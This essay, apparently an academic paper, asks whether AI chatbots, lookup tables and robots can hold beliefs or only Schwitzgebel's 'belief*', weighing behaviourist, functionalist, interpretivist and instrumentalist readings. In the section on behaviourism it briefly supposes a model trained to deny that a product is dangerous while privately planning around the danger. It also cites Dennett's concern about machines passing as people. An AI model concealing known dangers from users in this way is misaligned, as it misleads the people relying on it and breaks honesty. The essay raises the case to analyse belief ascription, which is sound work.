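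Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini point out that few theories require a belief to come with any experience. This doesn't count against Schwitzgebel's view, because he agrees that a sleeping accountant can believe that the tax return is due in April. He requires only that the accountant be disposed to have certain experiences, such as surprise on learning that the deadline was in March.

They also say that, as far as they know, Schwitzgebel has never argued that including experience makes for a better theory. A narrow dispositionalist can already answer the usual objections to behaviourism by including cognitive dispositions, such as a readiness to draw certain conclusions. They were discussing his 2002 account, and his 2026 paper does argue for including experience, on the grounds that we care what a friend privately thinks of our boyfriend's dungarees as well as what she says. But a narrow dispositionalist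 can explain most of this example. The friend who hides her opinion would tell her sister the truth, and she wouldn't let the boyfriend choose her a coat. To show that experience matters separately, we would need two friends who would do and infer the same things in every situation and differ only in what they felt. Schwitzgebel says that a pure case of this kind may be hard even to imagine coherently.

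Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's best example is an advanced alien species that contacts us. We could plausibly know that the aliens had beliefs and desires while still wondering whether they were conscious. Schwitzgebel could reply that we would be tacitly assuming they were conscious. Shevlin (2025), in *Behaviourism's Revenge*, tells a version without this assumption. People have exchanged ideas with the aliens for several years, and some have fallen in love with them, when scientists discover that, according to our best theories, the aliens have no conscious experience at all. Shevlin uses the story to ask about consciousness and about what we would owe the aliens, but it is also a good test case for belief. People might well decide that they had been wrong about what the aliens felt, but they seem much less likely to stop saying that the aliens believed a trade agreement ran until spring.

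Schwitzgebel can say that an in-between believer is still partly a believer, so people could go on speaking of its beliefs for most purposes. This reply is consistent, but it makes experience matter very little to how we use the word "belief". Intuitions about such cases differ and the question is not settled, but on these arguments the narrow account looks stronger.

If the narrow account is right, Schwitzgebel's answer fails, because his definition of belief without experience is the same as his definition of belief*. Robots that he classes as in-between believers would be full believers, and behaviourist instrumentalism would be true of belief if it is true of belief*.

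A representationalist could still give the same answer for a different reason. If belief requires an inner representation, something can have the belief* that Paris is the capital of France without believing it, whether or not it is conscious. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini think that some AI systems meet this requirement too. Each inhabitant of the simulated town of Smallville has a file of English sentences about what it has seen and what it wants. A program selects the important ones and passes them to a language model, which plans the inhabitant's day. The sentences can be true or false, they affect what the inhabitant does, and we can use them to explain its behaviour in the ordinary way. These are roughly Fodor's conditions for having beliefs, and Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini describe English as the inhabitants' "language of thought".

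### Whether belief* is behaviourist

Schwitzgebel may have been too quick to accept the charge for belief*. His definition sounds functionalist, because it includes cognitive dispositions and one of his conditions allows a language model to "enter a state" that makes a later output more likely.

Block's lookup table, which stores a sensible reply to every possible conversation, helps to decide whether the distinction answers the charge. Suppose a user types that a meeting is in the French capital. From then on, the machine can use only stored conversations that begin this way, and in these the reply to "Where is the meeting?" is "Paris". The machine is now more disposed to output "Paris" than before. But nothing inside it keeps track of where the meeting is and combines with other information to produce the later replies.

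The answer therefore depends on what counts as a state. If a change in how the system would behave is enough, the table has all of Aunt Bertha's beliefs*, and belief* is behaviourist. If a state has to be a distinct inner condition that causes the output, the table arguably has no beliefs*, and belief* is functionalist.

Schwitzgebel's other remarks favour the behaviourist reading. He treats cognitive terms as placeholders and says that low-level functional architecture is not part of the surface. He also imagines something even stranger than Block's table, a figure of solid balsa wood that would always act exactly like someone who thinks plaid dungarees are hideous. He says that behaviourists and some interpretivists must credit the figure with this belief, though such a figure is presumably not physically possible. A functionalist would find it hard to agree, because solid wood has no parts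 that could play different roles. But the figure would have the belief*, since it would do everything the belief* requires.

So Schwitzgebel was right to call belief* behaviourist. It is a better behaviourism than Carnap's or Hempel's, because it defines many states together and so avoids the circularity that defeated their separate definitions. But it still has the problem of perfect actors, at least as the conditions stand. Suppose developers train a model to deny that a product is dangerous, but it still takes the danger into account when it plans deliveries. The model does not consistently say that the product is dangerous when asked, so a strict reading of the conditions implies that it lacks this belief*. Yet a safety researcher would particularly want to ascribe the belief in such a case.

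Schwitzgebel allows for further conditions, and his earlier example of Joe, who denies having beer because he wants to keep it, suggests one. We can excuse a model's denial if the rest of its behaviour shows what the model is hiding and why. But this excuse depends on what the model is trying to achieve, so belief* needs a matching notion of desire*.

Someone who wants to deny that the lookup table has beliefs could borrow a condition from *AI Wellbeing*. A marionette can behave in complicated ways, but we don't credit it with beliefs, because each movement results from the puppeteer's thoughts about that very movement. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini say the same about characters in a novel and about companies. When Microsoft sues Google, a lawyer files the papers because of what the lawyer believes Microsoft is doing. Block's table is like the marionette, since a programmer thought of every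 reply in advance. Nobody did this for a language model's replies, so the condition excludes the table but not chatbots.

A behaviourist can't adopt this condition, however, because it distinguishes between systems that would behave identically. It also wouldn't exclude a table that had come into existence by chance.

### Whether belief* is instrumentalist

Schwitzgebel says that an ascription of belief* need only be good enough for the purpose at hand. That alone doesn't make his view instrumentalist, because many ordinary descriptions work the same way without being instrumentalist. Hattangadi and Schoubye give the example of Malik, a five-year-old who is 130 centimetres tall. "Malik is quite tall" is true compared with other children of his age and false compared with people in general, though his height is the same in both cases. Similarly, a crossword solver and a chemist can set different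 standards for saying that a model believes* cobalt comes two places after manganese, while agreeing about how often it gives the right answer.

Purposes might affect which dispositions count, as well as how reliable they must be. Suppose a robot rolls to the second drawer at eight every morning because a timer starts it. It would do the same if the drawer were empty, and it can't answer questions. Staff who only want to keep out of its way could predict its route by saying that it believes* the pills are in that drawer. If only the route matters for their purpose, Schwitzgebel's rule seems to permit the ascription, although the robot has almost none of the right dispositions.

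Schwitzgebel could prevent this by letting purposes determine how strictly the conditions apply, but not which ones to ignore. The timer robot would then have no beliefs*, even if it were convenient to say that it did. On this reading, belief* is not instrumentalist in the strict sense, because an ascription can be useful and still false. He could therefore have denied the charge instead of accepting half of it.

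Schwitzgebel's earlier blog post *Industrial-Grade Realism about Beliefs That P* (2019) complicates the matter, because in it he described his own view of belief, rather than belief*, as "a kind of soft instrumentalism". He said that when we ascribe a belief, we use a shorthand that roughly captures what Dennett called a "real pattern" in how someone would act and react.

He contrasted this with the "industrial-grade realism" he found in Fodor, Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum. This is a strong form of representationalism in which the stored representation normally has exactly the content of the belief and is either there or not. Mandelbaum replied in the comments that, apart from some quibbles, this described his position fairly, and that he was willing to accept its commitments.

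Schwitzgebel accepted a form of instrumentalism about belief in 2019, and in 2026 he answered "No, not about belief" to the charge of behaviourist instrumentalism. The two statements are compatible because the charge combines both doctrines, and his 2019 view was not behaviourist, since the pattern he described already included feelings such as surprise. He also explained in the comments on *Industrial-Grade Realism about Beliefs That P* that he was a full realist about neurons and an instrumentalist only about the "middle level" of representations that P. He doubted the stored representations but did not doubt the pattern of dispositions.

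If instrumentalism means that an ascription need not match any further fact, this view is not instrumentalist, because an ascription of belief has to match the pattern. In his 2026 paper, he calls belief "real enough", though it is an everyday category and not a natural kind. The same is true of belief*, so the instrumentalist half of the charge doesn't help to distinguish the two. Soft instrumentalism applies to both, strict instrumentalism needn't apply to either, and belief and belief* differ only with respect to experience.

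### Whether a chatbot's text means anything

To have the belief* that Paris is the capital of France, a language model has to say so and rarely deny it. It can't say or deny anything unless its outputs mean something. Hattangadi and Schoubye argue that these outputs are meaningless, because meaning requires intentions that the models can't have.

Hattangadi and Schoubye support the first step with a story about Sita, who sees a baseball bat stuck in a window, mistakes it for the flying animal and says, "A bat is stuck in the window." Everyone else can see that it is a baseball bat and assumes that she means one. Hattangadi and Schoubye expect most people to agree that what Sita said is false. If so, her words were about the animal because she intended them to be, even though her listeners had a more natural interpretation available. The point extends beyond ambiguous words, because any string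 of sounds or marks could mean countless different things in different possible languages, so something has to determine which language the speaker is using.

A speaker need not be able to put the intentions into words. Separate inner concepts for the two kinds of bat would be enough, if those concepts guided what the speaker says. Hattangadi and Schoubye argue that language models lack even these concepts, because tokens often don't correspond to words and a model represents "bat" by the same list of numbers whichever kind is meant. Developers can train the same type of network on images or proteins, and nothing available to the network, they say, shows whether its numbers stand for language or "the brain activity of a fish".

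The weakness in this argument is that, although a model starts with the same numbers for "bat" in every sentence, its later layers change them according to the surrounding words. By the time it produces the next token, its inner state for "bat" differs between a sentence about caves and one about cricket, which looks much more like having two concepts.

Hattangadi and Schoubye have another argument that this reply does not answer. A community could speak English*, a language with the same grammar as English but wildly different meanings, and its writings could contain the same patterns of words as ours. A model trained on those writings would plausibly end up with the same weights as a model trained on English, and nothing inside either model would then show which language its outputs belonged to. Some philosophers answer that meaning also depends on history, so when an English-trained model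 writes "bats", the word refers to bats because the people who wrote its training text used it that way. Hattangadi and Schoubye reply that borrowing somebody's word requires an intention to use it as they did. In the philosopher Saul Kripke's example, someone who hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to a pet aardvark is no longer using it to talk about the emperor.

Belief* does not depend on how this dispute is settled. Hattangadi and Schoubye accept that readers give a model's outputs what they call "ersatz meaning" by pretending that a competent speaker produced them. We could do the same with a trail in the sand an ant had accidentally left in the shape of an English sentence. Schwitzgebel's conditions require little more than this. One of them refers to how we would naturally interpret the text if a human had written it, and he is willing to say that a robot merely "says*" where the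 pills are.

For ersatz meaning, Hattangadi and Schoubye recommend choosing whichever interpretation is likely to teach us most, since they think there is no correct one. If a chatbot answers a question about flying mammals by mentioning bats, we take it to mean the animals, because the sentence is then true and informative. But if we always chose the most informative interpretation, we would overlook some of the model's mistakes. It would be safer to check what else the model outputs. If it goes on to mention wings and caves, we should interpret "bat" as the animal, and if it mentions handles and innings, as the sports equipment. That pattern doesn't depend on which interpretation is useful to us. With a robot, we can also check which drawer it goes to after it outputs "the second drawer on the left".

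The argument is a greater problem for Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, who think the sentences in a Smallville inhabitant's memory can plainly be true or false. A language model wrote many of those sentences. If its outputs are meaningless, they are neither true nor false, and the inhabitants fail the first of Fodor's conditions.

### After the asterisk

Schwitzgebel's denial that belief is just a pattern of behaviour applies to belief in the current sense of the word. If people drop the asterisk, as he predicts, "belief" will mean what "belief*" means now, and the doctrine he rejects will be true of what people call belief.

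He can reply that changing the meaning of a word doesn't vindicate a theory. People who did calculations for a living were once called computers, and our using the word for laptops doesn't show that those people were machines. The reply is correct, but speakers often fail to notice that a word has changed its meaning. People who use one word for Ann and for a robot may conclude that Ann's state is nothing more than what the robot has, which would make them behaviourists about people.

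Schwitzgebel's own argument for superficialism also creates a problem here. He argued that "believe" should cover both Trina and Jordan, whose dispositions match but whose inner architectures differ, because it is most useful to have a word for what they share. But hospital staff would also benefit from a word for what a human nurse and a robot share when both expect to find the pills in the drawer. By the same reasoning, "believe" should always have meant what the nurse and the robot share, and dropping the asterisk would correct our language.

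The best reply is that the cases differ in what the shared word leaves out. Trina and Jordan have the same feelings as well as the same behaviour, so a word that covers both leaves out nothing we usually care about. A word that covers the nurse and the robot may leave out experience. That omission matters a great deal if we want to know what a friend thinks of us, but hardly at all if we want to know where someone will look for pills. "Believes" may already mean little more than "believes*" in some conversations and a good deal more in others.

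Turing (1950) made a similar forecast in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*. He considered the question "Can machines think?" too meaningless to discuss, but predicted that by the end of the century people would be able to "speak of machines thinking without expecting to be contradicted". He also predicted that in about fifty years an average judge would have no more than a 70 percent chance of telling a machine from a person after five minutes of questions. Machines took longer than that, but Shevlin reports recent large studies in which people mistook language models for humans about half the time. The language has changed more slowly, and the seminar speaker who mentioned a model's "reported beliefs" was contradicted at once.

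Turing expected both the use of words and educated opinion to change. Schwitzgebel's forecast requires only a change in the use of words. If opinion changes too, later speakers will disagree with many of us about what machines are like, as well as using the word more loosely.

Shevlin expects opinion to change about consciousness as well as thought. He argues that as people form long relationships with chatbots, many will sincerely come to regard them as conscious, and that scientists disagree too much to settle the matter. He also takes seriously a view he calls metaphysical behaviourism, on which whether something is conscious depends partly on how we interpret it and interact with it. This threatens Schwitzgebel's answer. Schwitzgebel expects people to find words other than "belief" to mark the difference that consciousness makes, but those words will be harder to find if "conscious" also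 comes to be about behaviour.

Shevlin does not fully endorse metaphysical behaviourism. When a cook drops a lobster into boiling water, there seems to be a fact about whether it suffers, and we cannot change that fact by talking about lobsters differently. He regards this as a powerful objection to the strongest version of the view. On a more moderate version, public attitudes should have some influence on whether we count a machine as conscious, but shouldn't decide the matter alone. The example also supports Schwitzgebel, because if there is a fact about whether a creature has experiences, belief and belief* really differ, even if later speakers have no convenient words for the difference.

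### Posłajko's higher bar

Schwitzgebel invites Posłajko to welcome the wider use of "belief", since Posłajko also thinks that belief has no hidden essence. Posłajko replies that someone who holds this view should still be able to say that a system only *seems* to be a believer. They can't appeal to the system's brain structure, inner representations or lack of experience to make that distinction, so Posłajko appeals to the rest of its dispositions.

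Posłajko imagines a robot that is "basically a mix of a chatbot and a Roomba". It answers questions, sometimes argues for its answers, and uses information to achieve aims that others have given it. But none of its dispositions would justify ascribing to it motives or plans of its own. Posłajko thinks this web of dispositions is probably too thin for belief. His preliminary proposal is that a true believer must be interpretable as an independent planner with its own motivations.

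How much independence belief requires is debatable. A soldier who wanted only to carry out orders would still have beliefs about where the enemy was. Posłajko could answer that the soldier also gets hungry, misses home and would make plans of his own if the army discharged him. The robot has no such dispositions.

Posłajko also asks whether we *should* call robots believers, even if we can. If belief has no hidden essence, we have some freedom to decide what the word applies to, and we ought to consider whether using it more widely would serve our social and moral aims.

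Posłajko cites Dennett, who long defended the idea that artificial systems could be true believers but eventually refused to count language models among them, calling them "counterfeit people". The phrase comes from a 2023 essay in *The Atlantic*, and it does not clearly support Posłajko's reading, because Dennett was worried about machines that pass for people. Schliesser (2023), in *Counterfeit digital persons*, points out that even if every person is an intentional system, an intentional system need not be a person. A commenter on Daily Nous' *Dennett on AI*, which reprints parts of the essay, makes the same distinction and says that Dennett was never concerned with counterfeit intentional systems. A counterfeit person could still be a real intentional system, just as a mule sold as a horse is still a real animal.

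Dennett's essay gives Posłajko's reading some support, because it describes our tendency to treat anything that talks sensibly like a person as "adopting what I have called the 'intentional stance'". But Dennett's proposed remedies are about deception. He wanted to outlaw making counterfeit people or passing them on, and suggested a hidden mark like the one that protects banknotes. Users could learn from such a mark that they were not talking to a person, but not whether the system had beliefs.

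The essay is more relevant to whether we ought to widen the use of "believes". Dennett thought the tendency to treat talking machines as people was almost impossible to resist, even for experts, and calling chatbots believers might strengthen it. This is a good reason to be careful about using the word for companion chatbots. The reason is weaker for a nursing robot that nobody mistakes for a person, and staff who avoided the word would lose a quick way to tell each other what the robot is likely to do. Laws that require chatbots to identify themselves as machines would also address Dennett's worry more directly than restrictions on the word.

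Whether current AI agents meet Posłajko's standard depends mostly on what "independent" means. They can certainly plan. Even the 2023 agents that *AI Wellbeing* describes made and revised plans, as today's coding agents do. Voyager, one of the 2023 agents, played Minecraft with the general aim of discovering and accomplishing as many different things as possible. It worked out how to make particular items and saved the instructions in a library of skills, which it then used to make more complicated items.

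Their motives are harder to assess. Voyager's developers chose its overall aim, and the Smallville researchers gave one inhabitant the goal of holding a party. Most current agents have few or no motives that nobody else supplied. But that is too strict a test of an independent motive, because people also get many of their aims from their parents, their employers and evolution.

It seems more reasonable to ask whether an agent has aims that persist from one task to the next and sometimes conflict with what its user wants. An assistant that refuses to help make a poison, however the user words the request, has a disposition that the user did not give it. Many current agents meet this standard at least in part. A bare language model probably doesn't, and Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini also doubt that bare models have stable enough desires to count as agents.

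Posłajko's proposal would distinguish belief from belief* even if belief did not require experience, because a chatbot could meet Schwitzgebel's conditions without having motives of its own. But it would not answer the charge of behaviourism. Posłajko here treats motives and plans as dispositions to behave too, so belief would just be a larger pattern of dispositions.

### Four cases compared

The table below applies the four accounts and belief* to one possible belief in each case: that the room is too cold (the thermostat), that Paris is the capital of France (the lookup table and the chatbot), and that the pills are in the drawer (the nursing robot). The interpretivist verdicts follow the pure version, with Dennett's requirement that belief talk must work better than a plainer description. None of the columns requires experience, but on Schwitzgebel's account of belief itself, a chatbot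 or robot without experience would be at best an in-between believer.

| | Behaviourism | Instrumentalism | Functionalism | Interpretivism | Belief* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Thermostat** | No: it has only a tiny part of the pattern | Only on the rare occasions when saying so helps | No: its state has few of the belief's causes and effects | No: a plain description works as well | No |
| **Lookup table** | Yes, if verbal behaviour is enough | Yes: nobody could predict its replies by searching it | No, unless a large group of entries counts as one inner state | Yes | Yes, if a "state" is just a change in what it would do |
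| **Chatbot** | Yes, if verbal behaviour is enough | Yes, if the ascription predicts its answers well | Undecided: nobody has shown that an inner state plays the whole role | Yes, if its answers are consistent enough | Yes for well-known facts, no where its answers vary too much |
| **Nursing robot** | Yes, if we can identify its goal without mentioning its beliefs | Yes | Depends on whether an inner state guides both its speech and its movements | Yes | Yes, if it also talks and searches appropriately |
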